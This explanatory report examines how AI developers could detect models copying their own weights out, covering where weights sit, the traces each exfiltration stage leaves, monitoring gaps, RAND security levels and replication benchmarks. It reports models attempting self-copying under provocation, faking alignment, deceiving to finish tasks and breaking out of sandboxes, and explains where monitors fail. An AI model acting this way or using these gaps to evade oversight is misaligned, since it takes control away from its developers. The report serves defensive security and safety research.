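# Detecting attempts by AI systems to copy their own weights

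## What is self-exfiltration, and where could it be noticed?

Self-exfiltration occurs when an AI model copies its own weights, without permission, to a place its developer does not control. In computer security, exfiltration means the unauthorised removal of data from a network. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they contain whatever it has learned. A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of these numbers and a much smaller program that applies them to the text it receives.

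Most leading developers keep their models' weights secret. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement, filters or monitoring. The weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) take up from hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Self-exfiltration isn't a concern for models whose developers publish the weights, since anyone can already get a copy.

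Self-exfiltration is a model's theft of itself. In September 2023, Jan Leike argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that whether a model can do this is the main thing to find out when assessing misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Leike then worked at OpenAI, where colleagues were building tests for other dangerous skills, from help with bioweapons to long-term planning. He was concerned about developers losing control of a model, meaning the ability to shut it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. His rule of thumb for control, as quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*, is "is the model running on your servers." A company can stop a model that does harm on its own servers once somebody notices, but if a copy does harm on someone else's server,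 the company has to find the owner and hope for an answer. Leike also thought a leak would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. An alarm is therefore much more useful during the transfer, when the company can still prevent the loss, than afterwards, when it has to search for the copies.

Leike distinguished between whether a model could copy itself out and whether it would try, which is a question about its alignment. There is some evidence that models will try when provoked. OpenAI's system card for its 2024 model o1, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a test in which o1 found memos, supposedly from its developers, that called it misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model. The testers had written the memos to tempt it, so the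 2% figure doesn't show how often o1 would do this in ordinary use.

He guessed that an escaped copy would probably fall behind newer models, since training a better one takes many chips and world-class skill, and that it might find a niche, possibly a criminal one, that paid for its cloud computing. Even that would require accounts, money and rented machines, and other people keep records of those.

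### Where the weights are

People often talk about "the machine the AI is running on", and for an agent there is usually no such single machine. An agent is a model connected to tools by software that calls it repeatedly and carries out the actions it chooses. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from a group that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their intentions, separates three jobs that will almost surely sit on different computers:

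- The inference server holds the weights and computes the model's answers.
- The scaffold server runs the agent's loop. It keeps the history of the task, sends it to the inference server, reads the reply and decides what to do with it.
- The execution server, or sandbox, is the restricted machine on which the agent's code runs.

At each step, the loop software sends the inference server a description of the task and everything done so far. The server returns text, which may contain a command to run. The loop software passes the command to the sandbox, adds the output to the history and calls the server again. The model's commands run in the sandbox, but its weights never go there. The loop software is also the natural place for a check, because every proposed action passes through it before it is carried out. The software can have a second, more trusted model assess whether the action looks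 safe, and send doubtful ones to a person.

Breaking out of its sandbox does not by itself give an agent access to its weights. Redwood Research gives the example of a Claude agent whose code runs on someone's laptop while its weights stay in Anthropic's data centre. The agent could try to hack into the data centre, but it would start with no advantage over any other outside hacker. The difficulty would depend on the company's defences, which RAND, a research institute, grades from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of attacker they can withstand. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents took credentials, some internal data and code from those systems.

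Companies have ordinary engineering reasons for this separation, which makes it more believable than if it rested on caution alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes how the company first put the loop software, the sandbox and the log of each session in one container. When the container failed, the session was lost, and any code that Claude wrote could reach the credentials stored there. Anthropic then moved the loop and the log out of the container, and put the credentials where the sandbox cannot reach them. Investigators can also trust a log kept outside the sandbox more, because code running inside can't simply edit it.

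This separation has gaps, though. Some research, such as having an agent modify a model, requires the weights to be on the execution server itself, which removes the first barrier. The machines also have to communicate, and a service that several of them share can become a route between them. OpenAI concluded after July that cutting off direct internet access had not been enough while workloads could still reach shared services. The software on the inference server is another gap, because models may write it. Redwood Research thinks that in a company where models do most of the programming, the most likely way for a model to reach the weights without a human accomplice is to change the company's own code and infrastructure. Code review and records of who deployed each change are therefore also places to look for attempts.

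An agent's loop software is small, and a copy of it could run on an outside computer while calling the developer's own inference server with stolen credentials or paid access. This is easy to confuse with self-exfiltration, but no weights leave the developer's servers. By Leike's rule of thumb, the developer still has control because it can cut off the calls, and every call passes through a machine it can monitor. The danger is that nobody recognises that the calls come from a copy of the agent's software.

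### Five stages and their traces

An attempt to copy the weights out and run them has to get several things done, and each can leave a record somewhere.

| Stage | Possible trace | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Access logs: which account or program opened the file, and from where | The developer's security team |
| Preparing them for transfer | Disk space filling up, unusual processor activity | The security team |
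| Sending them | The volume of outgoing data and its destination | The security team, sometimes a network provider |
| Obtaining a machine elsewhere | New accounts, identity checks, payments | Cloud and payment companies |
| Running there | Long use of expensive chips, traffic to and from them | The hosting company |

The steps of self-exfiltration can happen in any order. A transfer needs a destination, so the AI system may set up the outside account first, and that account could then be the earliest warning.

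Reading the weights file is normal, since inference servers load it whenever they start and researchers open it for experiments. An access log is useful because it can show an unusual reader, such as an account that has never opened the file before or a machine that isn't meant to serve the model. Leike observes that theft gets easier as more employees have direct access to the weights. Wider access also makes detection harder, because an unusual reader is harder to pick out among many legitimate ones.

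Preparation is probably the weakest of the five signals. A second copy of a two-terabyte file takes up two terabytes of disk, and compressing or encrypting it keeps processors busy for a while. But engineers routinely compress, convert and move models, so a security team would need to know well what is normal on each machine before such activity stood out.

The size of the weights file helps the defender when the file is being sent. Engineers call data leaving a protected network egress, and the rules on where it may go and how much may leave are egress controls. Redwood Research sees no reason to let inference servers open outgoing connections. If a company enforces that restriction, even one attempted connection is suspicious, whatever it carries. Suspicious activity is harder to identify in sandboxes with internet access, but an agent that looks up documentation has no evident need to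 upload terabytes. OpenAI's plan after the July intrusion puts detectors for break-ins, exfiltration and high data volume on the connections it permits.

The last two stages happen mostly out of the developer's sight. Redwood Research points out that an agent might have trouble finding an outside server to receive such a large file, as most people would. This looks easier since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used a stranger's storage account as a staging area. But running a model takes much more hardware than storing it. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, supposes that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model of 2026, needs twenty or thirty of Nvidia's B300 chips. Few data centres could host it, and an intruder there would occupy millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so he expects somebody to notice. His number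 is an outsider's guess, and the argument is weaker for smaller models, which fit on machines that anyone can rent by the hour.

Two teams inside the company watch for different signs. The security team monitors logins, files, connections and privilege changes on the company's machines. A second team, which may be part of the safety research group, monitors what the model writes and does. Its monitoring tools process the agent's reasoning and commands, and can in principle detect a plan before the agent opens any files. OpenAI lists data exfiltration among the signs its reasoning monitors look for, and has connected them to a system that alerts security and research staff together. The second team can monitor the model only on the developer's systems, so it cannot read the reasoning of a copy running elsewhere.

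From then on the developer depends on outside providers, who have their own records and their own reasons to check them, such as an unpaid bill or a break-in. Providers may also notice the activity before the developer does. In its public notice of the July intrusion, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's staff with detecting and stopping the activity on their own systems. They had begun containing it before OpenAI's teams got in touch. But a cloud company has little reason to ask what model a paying customer is running.

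The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has made a comparable breakdown for a different purpose. Its RepliBench test suite draws on fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that works back from a failure to the events that must all occur to produce it. The institute used this method to identify four capabilities, all of which a model needs to replicate on its own. The same structure helps detection, since an alarm at any one stage may be enough if it comes before the transfer is complete.

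### Missed attempts, false alarms and delay

A detector can fail by missing a real attempt (a missed detection), flagging something harmless (a false alarm), or flagging a real attempt too late. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. The detection delay is the time from the start of an attempt until someone can act on it.

Suppose a developer's agents make one million calls a day to the model, and ten of those calls are part of real self-exfiltration attempts. That rate, one in 100,000, is intentionally high. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the Canadian company Cohere reported a lower rate for a much milder event, in which a model under evaluation tried to upload a test file to an outside server and the sandbox blocked it. No weights were involved, and Cohere could not tell whether the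 behaviour was deliberate.

A good detector might catch nine in ten real attempts and flag only one harmless call in a thousand. On an average day, it would catch nine of the ten real attempts and also flag about 1,000 of the roughly one million harmless calls. Fewer than one in a hundred of the resulting 1,009 or so alerts would be real. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 168 hours to read, which is a full working day for 21 people. The developer can make the detector stricter about what it flags, but if that cuts false alarms to 100 a day, the detector will usually miss more real attempts too, perhaps catching only six in ten.

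A second detector that monitors a different trace can catch some of the attempts that the first one misses. If each detector misses one attempt in ten and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. Two detectors that read the same log don't meet this condition, because both will fail if the log is incomplete.

To see the effect of delay, suppose one of the real attempts is a transfer of the two-terabyte file at 100 megabytes per second, which takes about five and a half hours. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot show this conclusively, they should pause the activity anyway, so some harmless experiments will stop too. If the monitors catch the transfer at its start and both steps take the full half hour, 360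 gigabytes will have been copied by the time anyone intervenes. That is 18% of the file, which is not enough to run the model. If the alert is instead queued among a thousand others and nobody opens it until the next morning, the whole file will have been copied.

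## How does watching for a model differ from stopping an outside thief?

A spy trying to steal a frontier model's weights and a model trying to copy itself both have to move a very large file. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study based on interviews with more than thirty experts, counts the file's size as an advantage for the defender. That advantage doesn't extend to the methods used to build a model, which take up far less space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of these methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

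Many defences therefore work against both. If a company keeps the weights in a few central places, it has fewer machines to monitor. If researchers can reach the weights only through software that returns answers but never the weights file, neither an employee nor an agent can simply copy it. Limits on outgoing data slow any transfer, but RAND's experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused legitimate users little disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

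One of RAND's recommended tests looks a lot like self-exfiltration. Staff place a program next to the weights, and the program tries to replicate itself and contact an outside address. If it succeeds, the isolation has a gap. Many classified networks are tested this way. One expert told RAND that these supposedly isolated networks still made unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year. A developer should therefore expect some gaps, and some harmless alarms, even in a well-guarded system.

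### Five security levels, and whom they are meant to stop

Each of RAND's levels, SL1 to SL5, includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attacker's effort | A measure added here that helps detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Logs that users cannot edit |
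| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access | Automatic alerts for unusual activity |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Alerts for any traffic that matches no known use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervision of everyone who works with the weights |

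In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Every attacker on this scale is a person or an organisation, measured by staff, time and money, and the model itself is not included. RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to the weights. A few involve an outsider misusing the model as a tool, but none involves a model acting on its own. The closest category is insiders, and its examples are disgruntled employees and senior researchers. An SL3 rating describes protection against people like these. Whether that protection also works against a model depends on which of the security measures the model would encounter.

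More recent work does include the model as a possible threat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to develop a standard for SL5, with over 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip makers and national security. The standard's *Threat Model* page calls models that may try to exfiltrate themselves "a distinct form of insider threat". It adds that defences against them overlap substantially with those against states, and that the current version of the standard has no measures specific to misaligned AI.

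Sources disagree about how far that overlap goes. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, argues that conventional cyber security cannot be the answer to AI insiders. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* concerns models at work in US government agencies, and holds that the risk they pose can be "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the overlap changes over the course of an attempt. The defences overlap most at the end, when the file has to move, and much less at the start, because a lot of ordinary security consists of keeping attackers out and the developer has let the model in.

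### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

Developers' security standards also have to specify attackers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets AI Safety Levels, which tie a model's protection to its capabilities. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, in 2025 to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before establishing whether the model required it. It describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a limit on the rate of outgoing data. The controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing.

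Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, quotes the full list of attackers from version 2.2 of the policy. ASL-3 covered hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated" insiders. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

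This definition led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic meets its standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold copies of Claude's weights. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. He also argued that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the ASL-3 protections apply to cloud environments without exception. His colleague Holden Karnofsky replied that the scenario was out of scope, because he counted people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders.

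Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under this reading, while he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But he conceded that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", and said he would push for a clearer version. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence of a theft or a failed control, and outsiders cannot inspect the controls, so the dispute is still about what the policy promised.

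The same definition matters for models, which appear on neither of Anthropic's lists. If models are judged by access, an agent confined to a sandbox would resemble an ordinary employee, whom ASL-3 covers, while an agent that maintains the inference servers would resemble a sophisticated insider, whom it doesn't cover. ASL-3 would then exclude the agents with the best opportunity to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 is broader, since its insiders include people with significant access. Anthropic says it will keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

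### A model starts inside and works fast

An outside thief has to get in first, and the attempt often produces early warnings, such as failed logins or a deceptive email that an employee reports. An agent receives an account when it starts work, so there is no break-in to detect, and the security team can only judge what the account does afterwards. If the agent works under an engineer's account, its actions will be logged as the engineer's. RAND calls for every user to have a separate account even at SL1. Giving each agent its own account as well would distinguish its actions from the engineer's and let the company withdraw the agent's permissions without locking out the engineer.

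An agent inside the network usually runs in a sandbox separate from the inference server, where the weights are. Its advantage over an outside thief depends on the permissions people give it, and limits designed for people may not account for this. At SL3, for example, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out. If each person gave ten agents the same permissions, 1,100 people and agents would have access, and the company would still be within the limit.

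Two-person approval has a similar weakness. It works because two employees are unlikely to share the same bad motive. Two copies of a model might well share a motive, so a company that lets models review code should count approvals from both copies as a single approval.

Copies also let an attacker get more done before anyone responds. Suppose 200 copies of an agent work for ten hours overnight, each at the pace of a competent engineer. Together they do 2,000 hours of work, about a working year for one person. A criminal group would have to recruit and pay people to do that much work, while a developer that uses agents already has the software and chips to run the copies.

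Some of RAND's measures take away this advantage, although RAND designed them with people in mind. At SL4, any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours before approval, so that several people can see it and block it. This is meant to stop an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers from pushing a change through overnight, but it would delay a fast model just as well. At SL3, detectors also add up activity across all users, because many accounts that each do a little can look harmless one at a time. Many copies of an agent can look harmless in the same way.

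Working speed makes no difference to the transfer itself, because the network sets the same pace for people and models.

### A model cannot carry a disk

RAND covers physical theft at length, from devices that intruders plug into a computer to armed break-ins. Guards, locked doors and bans on phones near the servers help against human thieves but not against a model acting alone, which has to use the network. The defender therefore has fewer routes to watch, as long as no person helps the model.

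A person might help a model copy its weights without realising it. RAND notes that spies who recruit employees rarely need to reveal whom they work for, and can tailor their story to the employee's beliefs. A model that talks to staff all day has chances to try something similar. Existing defences against insider theft are useful here too. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A company could train its staff to report any request from a model to copy or carry files, just as they would report such a request from a colleague.

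A model could also help a person steal its weights. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a malicious employee could get a well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government. The log would show an agent's commands, as it would in a case of self-exfiltration, so investigators would also need a record of the agent's instructions and who gave them to tell the two apart.

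### What the developer can know about a model

A developer can record an agent's commands and often its written reasoning, whereas an employer sees only part of what employees do and nothing of what they think. Many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones beyond what is in their instructions and files, so a plan that spans several tasks has to be written down somewhere, which leaves a trace. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints.

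The developer can also test a model in ways that it can't test an employee. RAND suggests occasional integrity tests for staff at SL4, but says it is unclear how well they predict misconduct. A person might take such a test a few times in a career, while a developer can give the same model thousands of staged opportunities to copy its weights, changing one detail at a time. Apollo Research recommends that the US government evaluate models before deployment and continuously afterwards.

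Even a large number of tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model makes no attempt in 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A company that runs 100,000 agent tasks a day could still face up to 100 attempts daily. This estimate holds only if the trials resemble real work closely enough for the model to behave the same way in both. A developer can use tests to decide how closely to monitor a model, but not as a substitute for monitoring.

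If something goes wrong, the developer can switch the model off. It has no such power over a foreign intelligence service, and it usually needs some evidence of wrongdoing to suspend an employee. Transformer describes how OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it ignored instructions and posted benchmark results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company restored the model after improving its safeguards. Staff lost a tool they relied on in the meantime, and the prospect of such disruption may make a company slower to act on an ambiguous alert.

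Deterrence is the one area where employees are easier to deal with than a model. RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors access to the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with them. A model has no career or freedom to lose, so there is no good reason to assume such warnings would work on it.

### What if the weights never leave?

A model may not need to get its weights out. An agent with stolen credentials could start more copies of itself on the developer's own servers and work there without approval, which safety researchers call a rogue internal deployment. A monitor on outgoing data would not detect this, because no weights leave the developer's servers. The copies could still do harm, especially if they ran without the usual monitoring. Transformer raises the concern that a capable model inside a company could quietly distort the experiments its researchers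 rely on.

The reply is that such copies remain under the developer's control in Leike's sense, so the developer can search its machines, cancel the credentials and stop the programs. Several of RAND's measures against human thieves apply directly. Permissions that expire unless renewed limit how long a stolen credential is useful. Regular searches of the network can turn up unregistered copies of the weights. RAND also advises against leaving any separate, unmonitored route to a highly capable model.

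But the developer has to notice an extra copy before it can stop it, and total computer use is a poor way to find one. If a copy needs thirty chips, the upper end of Goedecke's guess for Claude Mythos, it takes up 0.3% of a data centre with 10,000 chips and could easily go unnoticed among idle machines and failed experiments. Matching every running program to a person who approved it would be far more likely to reveal the copy. The list of approvals has to be stored where agents cannot change it, and SL4 already requires this kind of protection for monitoring logs.

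The objection therefore holds for a developer that monitors only its outgoing data, but it is much weaker for one that knows what is running on its machines and who authorized it.

### Which signals work against whom

In the table, "thief" includes both outside attackers and dishonest employees.

| Signal | Works against | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins and reports of deceptive emails | Thief | An agent may already have a valid account |
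| Alarms on doors, searches for hidden devices | Thief | They matter for a model only if a person helps it |
| Background checks and colleagues' concerns | Thief | They can expose a model's human helper, but not the model |
| An unusual account opening the weights | Both | An agent may share an employee's account |
| Somebody opening a decoy copy of the weights | Both | Many of RAND's experts doubt that decoys work |
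| A large or unexpected outgoing transfer | Both | It shows nothing if the weights stay inside |
| A suspicious change to code that handles the weights | Both | Reviewers must be independent of whoever wrote it |
| An unregistered copy of the weights on the company's network | Both | Researchers also make copies for legitimate work |
| A running program that nobody approved | Both | The company needs a complete, protected list of approvals |
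| An agent's recorded commands and reasoning | Model, or a thief who uses one | The records cover only monitored systems |
| Attempts during staged tests | Model | Rare behaviour may not appear |

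## Which of the necessary skills do current models have?

How closely a developer needs to watch a model depends partly on whether the model could copy itself if it tried. Testers measure this by giving a model the whole task, or one part of it, in a sealed environment and counting how often it succeeds. *RepliBench*, a broad set of such tests published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, covers four abilities: getting hold of the weights, obtaining money or computers, getting a copy to run on a new machine, and keeping it running there out of human control.

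The suite has 20 task families. In one, the model has to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, which involves simulated checks by email and text message. In another, it has to set up working copies of itself across a network of machines, and each copy has to be able to do the same. AISI simulates outside services, such as payment companies, where it can.

AISI tested seven models and scored them on whether at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeded. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That's reasonable for measuring skill, since an agent can usually try again, but on a monitored network each failed attempt would also give someone another chance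 to notice.

Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracks 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. AISI still thought these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and in a real attempt a model would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. If a single failure ended the attempt, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four 13% of the time.

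RepliBench gives better evidence of what models can't do than of what they can, because a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate on its own, while one that passes them all might still fail in the real world. Scores above 60% are weaker evidence that a model can't replicate. AISI's figures stop in the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover any model released in 2026.

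### Finding a machine and starting a copy

A copied model needs somewhere to run, and it can rent a machine or break into one. AISI found in 2025 that models were already good at many of the steps in renting one. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose machines of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photo of an identity document. Many of the documents they produced were crude drawings. AISI expected later models to do better as image generation improved, so this result may be more out of date than the others.

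Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could get a machine by breaking into it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a named machine, find login details and set up a working copy of a model there. The target ran a web application with one planted weakness. The four kinds of weakness used, including SQL injection and broken access control, are common in real software, but the researchers chose easy examples. They also left the machine's login details within the application, which real companies rarely do, and gave the target suitable chips and no defensive software.

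The agent had to transfer the weights, the program that runs them, the software for its own agent loop, and its instructions. The largest model's weights were about 119 gigabytes. A run counted as a success once the copy answered a query.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them copy the largest Qwen model instead. Many runs ended when the model refused to take part, and the two columns show how much that affects the results.

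| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
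| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about 65% to 90%, but its lead over Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 is too large to be chance.

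Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 came almost entirely from the steps after hacking the target. The two older models gained full control of the target in every run that they didn't refuse. But Opus 4 got the weights onto the target in only eight of its 36 runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in 32 of 37 but then mostly failed to get the model working. Opus 4.6 got the weights across in 35 of 36 runs and usually got the model working.

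In 26 of Opus 4.5's runs, a very large file reached the target but no working copy followed, while six runs succeeded. Opus 4.6 had six such failures and 29 successes, so a developer watching for these transfers would have had fewer harmless failures to learn from. As models get better at the last steps, developers can rely less on catching a failed attempt before a successful one.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. After the largest Qwen model had set up a copy on one machine, they had that copy attack a second target, then repeated this with a third. The success rates, again excluding refusals, were 9% and 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The demonstration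 shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

In all these runs the researchers had prepared the next target and told the agent where to find it. A model on the open internet would have to find a machine that was both vulnerable and powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

More recently, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic tested models on cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, to see whether a small model could do without powerful machines. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2,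 a larger model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence.

These tests were simplified too. Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they say the copies might spread slowly, doubling in number over days. A frontier model is far too large for a television box, so the forecast doesn't apply to a developer's most valuable weights. The result on unfamiliar hardware is more relevant, because it suggests that even small models can work out how to set themselves up on a machine they haven't seen before.

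### Taking the weights from a guarded server

In Palisade's runs, the weights were on the agent's own machine, where it could read them freely, so no agent had to take them from a guarded server. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded the published copy from Hugging Face instead of transferring the weights itself. A model whose developer keeps the weights secret has neither option. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is therefore no evidence that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic, where an agent's sandbox and the inference server are separate machines.

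RepliBench tests whether a model can move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. In 2025, models still struggled with the more realistic defences. AISI counted this among the few tasks holding back replication as a whole.

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from frontier models, published some indirect evidence in its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The report drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. METR includes finding security flaws in this category. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Taking weights from a defended company would require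 both kinds of skill, since the agent would have to find a way in and avoid the people looking for it.

Developers could get a more direct answer by testing models against replicas of their own servers, but their published safety policies may not require this. Air and colleagues trace how these policies have come to give autonomous replication less weight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first treated it as a reason to apply ASL-3 protections. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, moved replication to a research category in 2025, so replication test results no longer decide whether a model can be released. Developers may still run such tests and report them in the system cards that accompany new models, but outsiders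 can't count on finding a score there.

### Running unnoticed inside the company

Inside an AI company, a model would already have the chips and software it needs. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the news site TechCrunch that unauthorised replication may be more likely there, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news report. In a rogue internal deployment, for example, the weights need not leave the company.

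METR examined the possibility of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

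Both of these limits depend on the company already suspecting something, and METR's conclusion is less reassuring about whether anyone would while the deployment was still small. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its evidence dates from February and March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

### Would a model try?

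The replication tests measure whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would try without being told. Apollo Research's 2024 test of o1 did measure that inclination, and the model tried to copy itself in 2% of cases, but the prompt was written to provoke such attempts.

Other experiments have found higher rates, also under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, over half of the tested models tried to replicate themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a system for managing many machines.

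However, AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took an egregious step to gain lasting power. A current model that started copying itself would therefore more likely be trying to complete an assigned task than to gain lasting power. A monitor that looked only for talk of escape could miss this kind of copying.

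Skill scores also depend on whether a model is willing to do the task. Some models in RepliBench noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished tasks they had never started. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs in the Palisade study. A low score can therefore come from a model that is able but unwilling, and a developer who mistakes this for inability may monitor the model too little. AISI searched over 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no signs of deliberate underperformance in the models' written reasoning, but noted that its monitors might miss some cases.

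### Would anyone have noticed?

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cyber security, considered the study valuable and probably the first of its kind, but told the paper that its test environments were "like soft jelly". Futurism reported his view that the results might look far less scary in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be far too conspicuous for a skilled attacker.

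Air and colleagues concede that their targets had no web application firewall, no limits on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, all of which a real network might have. Better-defended targets would presumably have lowered the success rates, though the study doesn't show by how much.

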